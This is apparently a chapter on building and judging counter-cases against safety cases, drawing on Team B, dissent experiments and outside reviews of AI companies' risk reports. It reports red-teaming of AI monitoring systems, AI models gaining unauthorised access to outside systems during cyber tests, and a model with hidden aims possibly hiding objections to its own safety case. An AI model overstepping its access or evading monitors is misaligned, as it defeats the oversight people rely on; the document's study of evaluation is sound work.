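Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the system and that they form their own understanding of it, using their own tools where possible. If an opposing team measures the pump's doses with the developers' faulty flow meter, it will get the same wrong readings.

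Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation, decide for themselves what to examine, and report their findings without needing the developers' permission. Without it, a product manager could tell the team not to examine insulin cartridges.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developers controls the budget. Otherwise the developers could end the work after the third unwelcome finding.

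The table compares five possible opponents for the pump's safety case.

| Who argues | What they know | What limits their independence |
|---|---|---|
| The authors of the safety case | Every shortcut, including tests that nobody wrote up | They would be attacking their own work, so they have none of the three kinds |
| Colleagues on another product | The company's tools and habits | They did not design the pump, but they share managers and a budget with the people who did |
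| A second team in the same company | Whatever is in the company's records | It can have its own budget and report to the board, but its wages still depend on the company's success |
| An outside body | What the developers show it, plus experience of other companies | It can have all three kinds, unless the developers choose it, pay it or control what it publishes |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand, plus incident reports from every manufacturer | It has all three kinds if it employs its own specialists, though they may come to share the industry's assumptions |

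Insiders' knowledge is hard to replace. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, Britain's Military Aviation Authority gives the job of managing risk to the operator, "who understands the system". Haddon-Cave listed "routine outsourcing to Industry" and "lack of vital operator input" among the failings of military safety cases before the Nimrod inquiry. An opposing team hired from outside could easily make the same mistake by never speaking to the nurses who fit the pump or the technicians who repair it.

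A regulator often has to make the final decision. If the officials who decide also write the counter-case, they will be judging their own argument. A regulator that wants to build a counter-case should give the job to staff who take no part in the decision.

A mixed team can avoid some of these losses. An outside body could lead the work and control the conclusions, while an engineer borrowed from the manufacturer shows it where to look for problems. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, are a similar compromise.

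### Working outwards from the developers

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes using several kinds of critic in turn. The procedure has a preliminary step and three rounds of challenge:

1. The company forms a safety case team with varied backgrounds. For a case about cyberattacks, it would include at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI.
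2. The team holds regular sessions to attack its own argument, with the help of pre-mortems, checklists and language models that search for defeaters.
3. The company appoints internal challengers, who are experts on the subject but have no direct part in building the case.
4. Third parties, such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, look for further defeaters.

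After each round of challenge, the developers revise the safety case to deal with what the critics found. They record anything they cannot readily fix as a residual doubt.

Colleagues who review the case first can catch simple errors, such as a test run on the wrong software version, so the outside experts can spend their few weeks on harder problems. The final round also matters because the paper recommends external challengers for any search meant to be comprehensive and credible.

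But the outsiders see the case only after the developers have improved it twice. If they also receive the list of earlier objections at the start, they may spend their time on variations of them. The procedure doesn't specify who chooses and pays the outsiders. It also produces only a collection of defeaters, which someone would still have to develop into a counter-case. The paper suggests the procedure but does not report a trial of it.

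### Do opposite biases cancel out?

The paper justifies the procedure with a distinction from psychology. People who aim for accuracy try to reach the right judgement, whatever it is, while people with another goal try to reach a particular judgement. Developers who write a safety case may be trying to conclude that their system is safe. Their critics should therefore have the opposite goal, so that the two sets of biases "cancel each other out", or at least correct each other substantially. The paper compares the developers to a defence lawyer and the critics to a prosecutor. Neither lawyer is impartial, but their contest is supposed to lead to an accurate verdict.

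The biases cancel only if they are about equally large and point in opposite directions. Suppose four in every 10,000 patients will have a serious reaction to the pump each year. The developers interpret the evidence favourably and estimate two, while the opposing team estimates six. An adjudicator who splits the difference will be exactly right. If the opposing team exaggerates more and estimates 14, the midpoint is eight, twice the true rate. If both sides rely on hospital records that miss half of all reactions, their estimates of two and six might fall to one and three. The midpoint is then two, half the true rate, and neither side has any reason to notice the error.

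A better argument for the courtroom is that each side has a motive to find the other's mistakes, and the adjudicator can check what they find. This can work even if one side is more biased than the other, but only if both are able to find the mistakes. Courts have rules to help with this. In many countries, for example, prosecutors must disclose evidence that would help the defence. With a safety case, the developers hold most of the evidence, and an opposing team may have no right to see it.

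The comparison also puts the burden of proof, oddly, on whoever argues that the system is unsafe. A criminal court acquits unless the prosecution proves guilt, because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. If the developers are the defence, the same rule would approve any system that nobody had proved dangerous. An organisation can have two sides argue the case without adopting that rule.

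The paper cites no evidence on how often trials reach the right verdict. Its main practical example is the missile defence review that Leveson described. A participant said the reviewers discovered the risk of an accidental launch partly because they lacked a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

This supports using outsiders, but it doesn't clearly support using opponents, because impartial outsiders might have found the same problems. A company could test this by giving two outside teams the same safety case and tools, then asking one to judge whether the system is safe and the other to argue that it isn't.

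### Experiments on assigned dissent

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether telling someone to disagree helps. In a 1986 laboratory experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to make a business decision. With devil's advocacy, half the group proposes a plan and the other half criticises it. With dialectical inquiry, the second half builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions. With the consensus method, everyone discusses the problem until they agree.

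Both methods that introduced conflict produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions, which is encouraging for counter-cases because an opposing team also has to build its own argument. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to work together again.

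The decisions may have been better because argument helped groups use more of what their members knew. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either form of conflict did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not.

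In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. They add that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports a similar trade-off. In a hidden-profile experiment, each team member has some information that the others lack, and the team can identify the best option only by pooling that information. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The pump's developers might accept that the adhesive is dangerous and still resent the people who proved it, just when the two sides need to work together on a replacement.

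Arguing an assigned position may also be less effective than arguing one's real view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really disagreed with devil's advocates whose own opinion was either unknown to the group, known to match the assigned position, or known to oppose it. The real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the advocates. An earlier study had suggested one reason: a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

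Even the advocates who believed what they were saying did worse than the real dissenter. Openly assigning a sincere critic to argue against the system may therefore not be enough. However, the experiment measured how dissent affected other people's thinking, and an opposing team also brings evidence, such as a photograph of a patient's skin, that a developer can't dismiss as easily as a role-player's opinion.

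A later experiment suggests that the two kinds of dissent can work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined what would stop groups from persisting with a losing choice. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. In some groups, all members had preferred the same alternative beforehand, while in others they had disagreed. A devil's advocate reduced the tendency to persist in the groups that had already disagreed.

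These were laboratory tasks, and none involved reading a long safety case or looking for faults in a machine. The results give some reason to prefer people with real doubts, but little evidence of how those people would behave if given several months, secret information and a chance to influence national policy. The United States tried something close to that in 1976.

### Team B

Every year, American intelligence agencies prepared a joint estimate of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed these estimates understated Soviet progress and asked for a rival analysis. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. In 1976 three outside panels, known together as Team B, examined the agencies' data. Two dealt with technical questions. The third and most famous,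 led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, dealt with Soviet objectives.

The third panel had much the same task as a team building a counter-case. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), says the panel had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. It also says the members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a more sombre view than the agencies did. They had twelve weeks, which they considered too short.

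The panel concluded that the official analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did, and wanted them mainly to deter an attack. It thought the Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and might believe they could achieve this.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) accepted that outside experts could legitimately challenge intelligence estimates. It praised the two technical panels, which had a useful exchange with the agencies. But it found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the panel on Soviet objectives. The agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Someone also leaked the dispute to the press in what the committee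 called a garbled and one-sided form.

The committee chose not to judge which side was right. Thirty years later, Podvig (2008) used Soviet records to address that question in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. Missile accuracy was one of the main technical issues, because a missile has to land close to an underground silo to destroy it. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads would fall, so a smaller radius means a more dangerous missile.

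| Source of the figure | Radius for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads |
|---|---|
| American agencies before Team B | About 470 metres |
| American agencies after Team B | About 400 metres |
| Soviet records | 650–700 metres |

The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and after Team B's challenge they overestimated it further. The true figure lay outside the range the two sides were arguing about, so their opposing biases did not cancel out. The Senate committee had found the exchange most rewarding on technical questions like this one, so a constructive discussion can still lead people further from the truth. Podvig notes that this revision was small and did not by itself change the overall assessment much. The larger errors came later, when the agencies greatly overestimated how many American missiles a Soviet attack could destroy.

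On objectives, Podvig found that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on helping its missiles survive an attack and comparatively little on making them accurate enough for a first strike. He concluded that it had neither a plan nor the capability to fight and win a nuclear war. His evidence on accuracy is firmer than his evidence on intentions. He had to infer the intentions largely from weapons programmes documented in one Soviet official's papers, and he does not claim that Soviet aims were harmless.

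Team B nevertheless had good reason to criticise the older estimates. In 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400–700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The CIA's retrospective *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* attributes such errors partly to a mistaken assumption about how large a force Soviet leaders would consider sufficient. Team B was therefore right about a flaw in the agencies' reasoning, but the conclusion it proposed instead was apparently wrong. In safety-case terms, it treated a good undercutting defeater as a rebutting one.

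Its discussion of anti-submarine weapons shows how this can happen. American analysts had found a large Soviet research programme on detecting submarines, but no working system of the new kind they feared. The panel wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one without anyone noticing. A search cannot reassure anyone if finding a system and failing to find one both count as signs of danger.

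The same passage makes a more modest and much better point, that the agencies had no basis for confidently ruling out Soviet success in the next ten years. The panel recommended a thorough review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", even though its own members had been chosen because they were not neutral.

### What Team B's defenders say

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who served on the committee, saw nothing wrong with the choice of members. In a statement attached to the committee's report, he argued that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. Any panel would face charges of bias from people who disliked its findings. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee could not assess the quality of an argument without asking whether it was true. He wanted several competing teams,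 each making the best case it could from the evidence. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) wrote that journalists and politicians had asked about the panel's motives but never whether its main conclusion was correct. He added that dissenting analysts inside the agencies had previously been confined to footnotes, and that Team B gave them enough support to be heard. He insisted that he had chosen the members himself, with Bush's approval, though the Senate committee had reported that members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the three panels.

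Some people still defend the exercise. In *From the Archives* (2025), the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted parts of the panel's report and argued that some of the faults the panel identified continue to affect American assessments of adversaries.

Moynihan's argument is sound up to a point. An opposing team has a one-sided task, and the broadly representative panel that the committee preferred is better suited to an impartial review. Wallop was also right that fair procedures do not guarantee a correct answer, as the figures on missile accuracy later showed. Pipes's complaint about motives is weaker. People who could not see the secret evidence had to decide how much to trust the panel, so they could reasonably ask whether its members would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence.

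### Selecting the members

An organisation can choose people who doubt a particular claim but would not object to every system of the kind. For the pump, a dermatologist who has treated reactions to similar adhesives has a specific reason for concern. Someone who distrusts all medical device companies would probably oppose a safe pump as readily as a dangerous one. The organisation can ask candidates, before they see the evidence, what finding would persuade them that the pump is safe, and avoid those who cannot name one.

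The team also needs people who doubt different things. De Dreu and Weingart cite research showing that team members add more value when their recommendations are not closely correlated. Five dermatologists might all overlook the cartridges, so a pharmacist or a nurse would be more useful than a fifth dermatologist. Nemeth warns in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that demographic diversity does not necessarily bring diverse opinions.

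It makes sense to include one respected member who expects the system to be safe. That person can attack the draft counter-case before the developers see it. On Team B, such a member could have asked what evidence would ever count against the existence of a hidden anti-submarine system. The rest of the team should still control the final argument, or the counter-case could become another compromise.

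Neither the developers nor anyone who already wants the system rejected should choose the team that argues against the safety case. In the 1976 Team B exercise, which challenged US intelligence estimates of Soviet strategic forces, the board that asked for the challenge already believed the estimates were too low, and the agencies being challenged remained responsible for the new estimate. An adjudicator with no stake in the result could choose the team from names that both sides suggest, and publish each member's financial interests and earlier statements about the system.

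The adjudicator should also compare the two teams' seniority and expertise. If the opposing team includes a famous professor and the developers send a junior engineer, the professor may win for reasons unrelated to the pump. With safety cases, the developers will often have the stronger team, because a large company's senior experts will face a few outsiders. Written exchanges can reduce the advantage of a confident speaker, and either side can ask for a more experienced colleague to answer a technical point.

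Finally, the team must be free to report that it could not build a good case. Team B's instructions allowed this, but its members were chosen because they were unlikely to do it.

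## Access, time and money for the opposing team

A well-chosen opposing team can still fail if the developers give it too little access, or access that comes too late. To argue that the pump is unsafe, the team needs a working pump, the company's records, people to question, and enough money and time to follow up on what it finds. The best evidence on how much access matters comes from outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and 2026.

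### What each shortage costs

| What the team needs | What it loses without it |
|---|---|
| The system and its tools | It can criticise the developers' tests but can't run its own, so it rarely finds a rebutting defeater |
| Test logs | It sees the scores but not how the system achieved them |
| Incident records | It has to rely on other companies' accidents, which the developers may call irrelevant |
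| Staff interviews | It learns what the procedures require, but not how often people skip them |
| Drafts of the safety case | It can't see which claims the developers weakened or dropped |
| Money | It reads instead of testing, because reading is cheaper |
| Time before the decision | Its findings arrive when changing course is expensive or impossible |

Direct access to a system can help an opposing team find weaknesses quickly. According to METR's *Updates*, the group's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one person from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. An opposing team could have used either set of findings against a claim that monitoring would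 catch a misbehaving model.

Logs can contain incidents that the developers have missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only when they were assembling material to share with METR.

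Anthropic's own staff made that discovery, so it doesn't show that METR would have found the incident. But it suggests that a team should ask for complete logs even if it has time to read only a sample, because the developers then have to check what they have.

Earlier drafts of a safety case are also useful, because the opposing team can ask about every change. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated three weeks apart. If the first draft for the pump manufacturer's AI agent contained a promise to pass on 99.9% of urgent messages and the figure is 99% in the final version, somebody should be able to explain why.

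### What a team can argue from public documents

Outside reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's safety case, working from public documents. Their experience suggests which counter-claims a team can support without special access.

| Counter-claim | Are public documents enough? |
|---|---|
| The safety case leaves key terms undefined | Yes, if the company has published the case |
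| The tests are too similar to each other | Yes, if the company has also published the tests |
| A general claim about people or companies is false | Often, because inquiries and news reports describe past accidents |
| The company lacks a necessary control | No, because a company may have controls that it doesn't describe |
| Monitoring misses dangerous behaviour | No, unless the company has published its failures |
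| The risk is slightly above the limit | Rarely, because the team needs exact figures |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that outsiders get the engineering documents behind a safety case, including those that identify hazards, estimate risks and set safety requirements. The reviewers did not know whether Google DeepMind had such documents, so they could argue that the published case was incomplete but not that the company had skipped the work.

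Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on exact figures. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research by a large factor, but less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that put the central estimate just below two. The private version added that this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

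Both versions are consistent with a figure below two. But a reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3, and would have had no basis for arguing that the company was close to the threshold.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its internal stress-testing team and another by METR.

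For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and written answers to questions, and let METR interview staff. METR and the internal reviewers both accepted the overall level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Seeing the internal review saves outsiders from rediscovering known problems, though it may steer them towards doubts insiders already had.

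METR continued to ask for non-public information. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) lists having received five passages missing from the public version, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In May 2026 the group was more critical of a different argument, about the risk from AI that automates research. METR (2026) wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model, and METR thought the cited results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size, the framing of the questions, and how finely they distinguished between answers. These objections are undercutting defeaters, because the answers could all be honest and still not support the conclusion.

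The October review examined Anthropic's safeguards in more depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or the company's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

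They also judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, after reading examples that the company had left out of the public version of its report. Yet METR did not have especially deep access, since its "relatively lightweight" review relied solely on the internal version.

These are critical reviews, not full counter-cases, because METR was trying to reach its own view of the risk and nobody had the job of building the strongest argument that the models were unsafe.

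A counter-case team could have started from the same findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later ones are that oversight will probably prevent catastrophic harm. Since METR's agreement depended mainly on limited capabilities, the team would have looked for evidence that the models could do more than the tests showed. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation. The team could then have used the withheld examples against the claims about oversight. Its argument might still have failed, but the adjudicator would have seen how much of the safety case depended on the models being unable to do harm.

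METR had wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, including to the private risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The right to publish

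In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to reduce the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

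Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions. Under the older terms, which applied to the October review, Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish.

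In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to act as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A delay can damage an opposing team's work as much as a veto. If the company launches a system on Monday and the team publishes its counter-case on Friday, the counter-case comes too late to influence the launch. An agreed scope can cause similar trouble, since a team with permission to examine only the model may discover that the main danger comes from the software around it.

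Redactions matter even when a team can state its conclusion. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

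Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an AI incident, objects to this kind of dependence. She argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists can form their own views and judge the quality of the investigation (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She also thinks AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should focus on producing new evidence. On this view, a counter-case that only criticizes the wording of a safety case would be a poor use of scarce access.

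The problem is worse for a counter-case than for an impartial review. Readers know that a counter-case sets out to argue one side, so they have good reason to distrust its conclusion if they can't see what supports it. The company can reasonably keep some information from its competitors, but the adjudicator should always receive the unredacted version.

An evaluator can also combine findings from several companies. METR did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication. A combined report can reveal shared weaknesses, but a decision about one system needs findings about that system.

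METR's May review shows that an evaluator can publicly reject a company's argument. A published conclusion that a system is unsafe would harm the company more than a rejected argument. METR's October and November reviews did not test whether an evaluator could publish one, since METR agreed in both that the risk was low. Before an opposing team starts work, it should have a written guarantee that it can publish such a conclusion. The contract should also give the company a short, fixed period to propose redactions, and let a third party settle disputes about them.

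### Who pays, and who can end the work

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit and raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less likely to need any one company's business. A small consultancy that earns half its income from one developer would be in a much weaker position, even if its contract guaranteed complete editorial freedom.

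A company can also put pressure on a team by withdrawing access. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators but before it published the details, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also cited METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

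The October terms partly address this criticism, because Anthropic gave up its veto. But METR is still not a regulator, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The risk that METR would announce its loss of access, and embarrass Anthropic, might discourage that. This protection is weakest when METR's finding would embarrass Anthropic more than the announcement would.

It is safer for the developers to pay the full budget to a third party before the work begins, and for only the adjudicator to be able to end the contract early. If the developers withdraw access, the team should report what it had asked for and which counter-claims it could no longer test. The adjudicator shouldn't treat a refusal as proof of danger, since the developers may have a legitimate reason, but they shouldn't be able to rely on evidence that they prevented the team from checking.

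The team also has to protect what it receives. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. A company may reasonably refuse to send unreleased results to a team without good security, so the team's budget has to cover security.

Access is of little use to people who don't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

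### Objections drafted by language models

A language model can read a long safety case in minutes and suggest dozens of objections. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues tried this on the safety arguments for two systems. In their initial results, the models found both known defeaters and plausible ones that people had not foreseen. Two systems are a small sample, and the models may have reproduced known defeaters that were published before their training.

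As Gohar and colleagues note in their paper on Defeater Cards, most later work has used models while developers are first writing a safety case. It has paid less attention to audits. An opposing team has a different task because the developers have already removed the obvious mistakes.

Models may also be better at producing objections than at ranking them. Copies of one model gave similar probabilities to seven of the eight objections to the cyberattack safety case, so a team that relied on those ratings would have little basis for deciding which objections to investigate first.

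A useful test would count the bad suggestions as well as the good ones. Suppose researchers plant 20 errors in a safety case and a model raises 60 objections. Fourteen match planted errors, ten identify other real flaws, and 36 are worthless. The model has found 70% of the planted errors, but 60% of its list is useless. If a person needs half an hour to dismiss each bad objection, that costs 18 hours. This would be a good bargain for a team with three months, and a poor one for a reviewer with two days. (These figures are invented.)

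Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Asking a model to argue against its own safety case is also risky, because a model with hidden aims would have a reason to leave out the objection most likely to expose them. Even an honest model could have the same blind spot that made the tests misleading.

The team can still use the objections such a model finds, because an objection about a faulty test is just as easy to check whatever its source. A lack of objections is much weaker evidence, so if the model under review reads the whole safety case and finds nothing wrong, the team should not count that in the system's favour.

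Using another developer's model removes the most direct conflict of interest, though models trained on similar material may overlook similar things. The team may also have to send confidential documents to a competitor, unless it can run the model on its own computers. In either case, the team should record which objections came from a model. The Defeater Card has a place for this, since it covers the background of human and automated contributors.

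### An illustrative budget and timetable

Suppose a company wants to give an AI agent wide access to its internal systems, and an adjudicator orders a counter-case. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a week of one person's time costs $6,000, including overheads.

| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | 12 weeks | $72,000 |
| Two AI testers | 12 weeks each | $144,000 |
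| Safety engineer | 10 weeks | $60,000 |
| Expert on the most serious hazard | 6 weeks | $36,000 |
| Member who expects the system to be safe, to attack the draft | 3 weeks | $18,000 |
| Computing and use of the model | | $100,000 |
| Legal advice, secure equipment and travel | | $40,000 |
| Reserve of about 15% | | $70,000 |
| **Total** | **55 person-weeks** | **$540,000** |

This is about three times as much work as the Google DeepMind review, mostly because the team runs its own tests. The company also pays for one of its engineers to spend one day a week explaining the systems to the team and finding records.

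| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| Before week 1 | The company pays the budget to a third party, signs the publication terms and opens the team's accounts |
| 1–2 | The team agrees the scope and lists possible failures without reading the safety case |
| 3–4 | It reads the safety case, earlier drafts and incident records, chooses up to four counter-claims, and sets thresholds for its tests |
| 5–8 | It runs the tests, reads logs and interviews staff |
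| 9 | It drafts the counter-case, and the member who expects the system to be safe attacks it |
| 10 | The developers reply in writing |
| 11 | The team checks the replies and withdraws any counter-claim that has failed |
| 12 | The adjudicator receives the full counter-case, and the company proposes redactions for the public version |
| 13–14 | The adjudicator reads both cases and decides |

The timetable starts when the accounts work, not when the company signs the contract. If access arrives two weeks late, the decision should be postponed by two weeks. Otherwise the developers could weaken the counter-case just by being slow. If they change the agent in week 7, the team can use the reserve to repeat its most important tests on the new version.

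With only $50,000, the team could afford about eight person-weeks of work and no computing. It should then give up on proving that the agent is dangerous, ask for the developers' raw test logs, and try to show that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

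## Weighing the two arguments against each other

The adjudicator has two documents that reach opposite conclusions, often in different terms. The adjudicator should identify exactly where they disagree, work out which arguments still stand after the replies, and then judge how strongly the evidence favours either side. Simply choosing the document that reads more convincingly would reward good writing.

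### Matching claims with counter-claims

The adjudicator can start by numbering the claims in the safety case and writing the opposing counter-claim next to each one. Barrett and colleagues did something similar in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, where they added labels for defeaters to a copy of Google DeepMind's diagram. The label D1.1-2, for example, means the second defeater aimed at claim 1.1. A reader can then see which parts of the argument have been challenged.

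The next step is to check whether a claim and its counter-claim could both be true. Suppose the pump's developers claim that it never delivers more than the volume set by the nurse, while the opposing team claims that some patients will receive twice their intended dose. Both can be true if patients sometimes load the stronger of the two insulin cartridges by mistake. The dispute is then about whether the safety case should have covered loading errors.

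Some claims will have no counter-claim. The adjudicator should treat them as unchallenged, but not as agreed, because the opposing team may have lacked the time or access to examine them.

### Four kinds of dispute

Once the claims are in pairs, the adjudicator can sort the disagreements by what would settle them.

| Kind of dispute | Example from the pump | Example from the Google DeepMind review | What would help to settle it |
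|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does "routine use" include loading the cartridge? | Does "internal deployment" mean the AI laboratory or all of Google? | Wording that both sides accept, or that the adjudicator imposes |
| Fact | How many patients load the wrong cartridge? | How many of the eleven awareness tests follow the same pattern? | A count, a measurement or a new test |
| Inference | Do reactions to the old pump show how patients will react to the new one? | Does a model that fails the tests also lack the ability in real use? | Evidence about the link between the two |
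| Acceptable risk | Is one serious reaction a year for every 10,000 patients too many? | How strong must the evidence be before the company uses the model? | A decision by someone with the authority to accept the risk |

Settling definitions first makes sense because a factual dispute may then disappear. If the developers of the message-sorting agent call a message urgent when the patient needs help within an hour, and the opposing team uses a limit of one day, they will count different messages. Each could be right, under its own definition, about how many urgent messages the agent misses.

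People can easily mistake a dispute about inference for one about fact. To prevent this, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Its example is American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. But all the measurements came from planes that had survived, so counting the holes more carefully would not have corrected the mistake. The low figure for engines suggested that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and the statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where there were no holes.

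Two sides can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues decided how much rigour to demand of Google DeepMind by considering how severe the possible harm was, how many people or systems it could affect, and whether anyone could control it. They concluded that the case needed a very high standard of evidence. Google DeepMind had published no such analysis. Someone who thought the model would have only a minor role inside the company could accept every factual point in the review and still find the evidence adequate.

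### Which arguments survive the replies

After several rounds of objections and answers, it can be hard to tell which side is ahead. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a way to work this out using an "argumentation framework", which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. He deliberately leaves out the content of the arguments.

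Dung defines several ways to read such a framework. The most cautious gives what he calls the grounded extension. For a dispute with a limited number of arguments, an adjudicator can find it like this:

1. Accept every argument that no other argument attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers are all among the rejected ones.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. Any arguments left over remain undecided.

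In the dispute about the message-sorting agent, for example, the opposing team challenges the safety argument, and the developers reply with the figures from the first clinic.

If the exchange stops there, the adjudicator accepts the reply because nobody has attacked it. The adjudicator therefore rejects the counter-argument and accepts the safety argument, which has no other attacker left. But the opposing team then produces the figures from the other nineteen clinics, and nobody answers them. The adjudicator now has to accept this new argument and reject the developers' reply, and so has to accept the counter-argument and reject the safety argument.

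Two arguments can also attack each other. In a well-known example that Dung uses, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Both are attacked, so the adjudicator can accept neither at the first step, and both remain undecided. A bolder reading, which Dung calls credulous, allows two defensible positions, each accepting one of the arguments.

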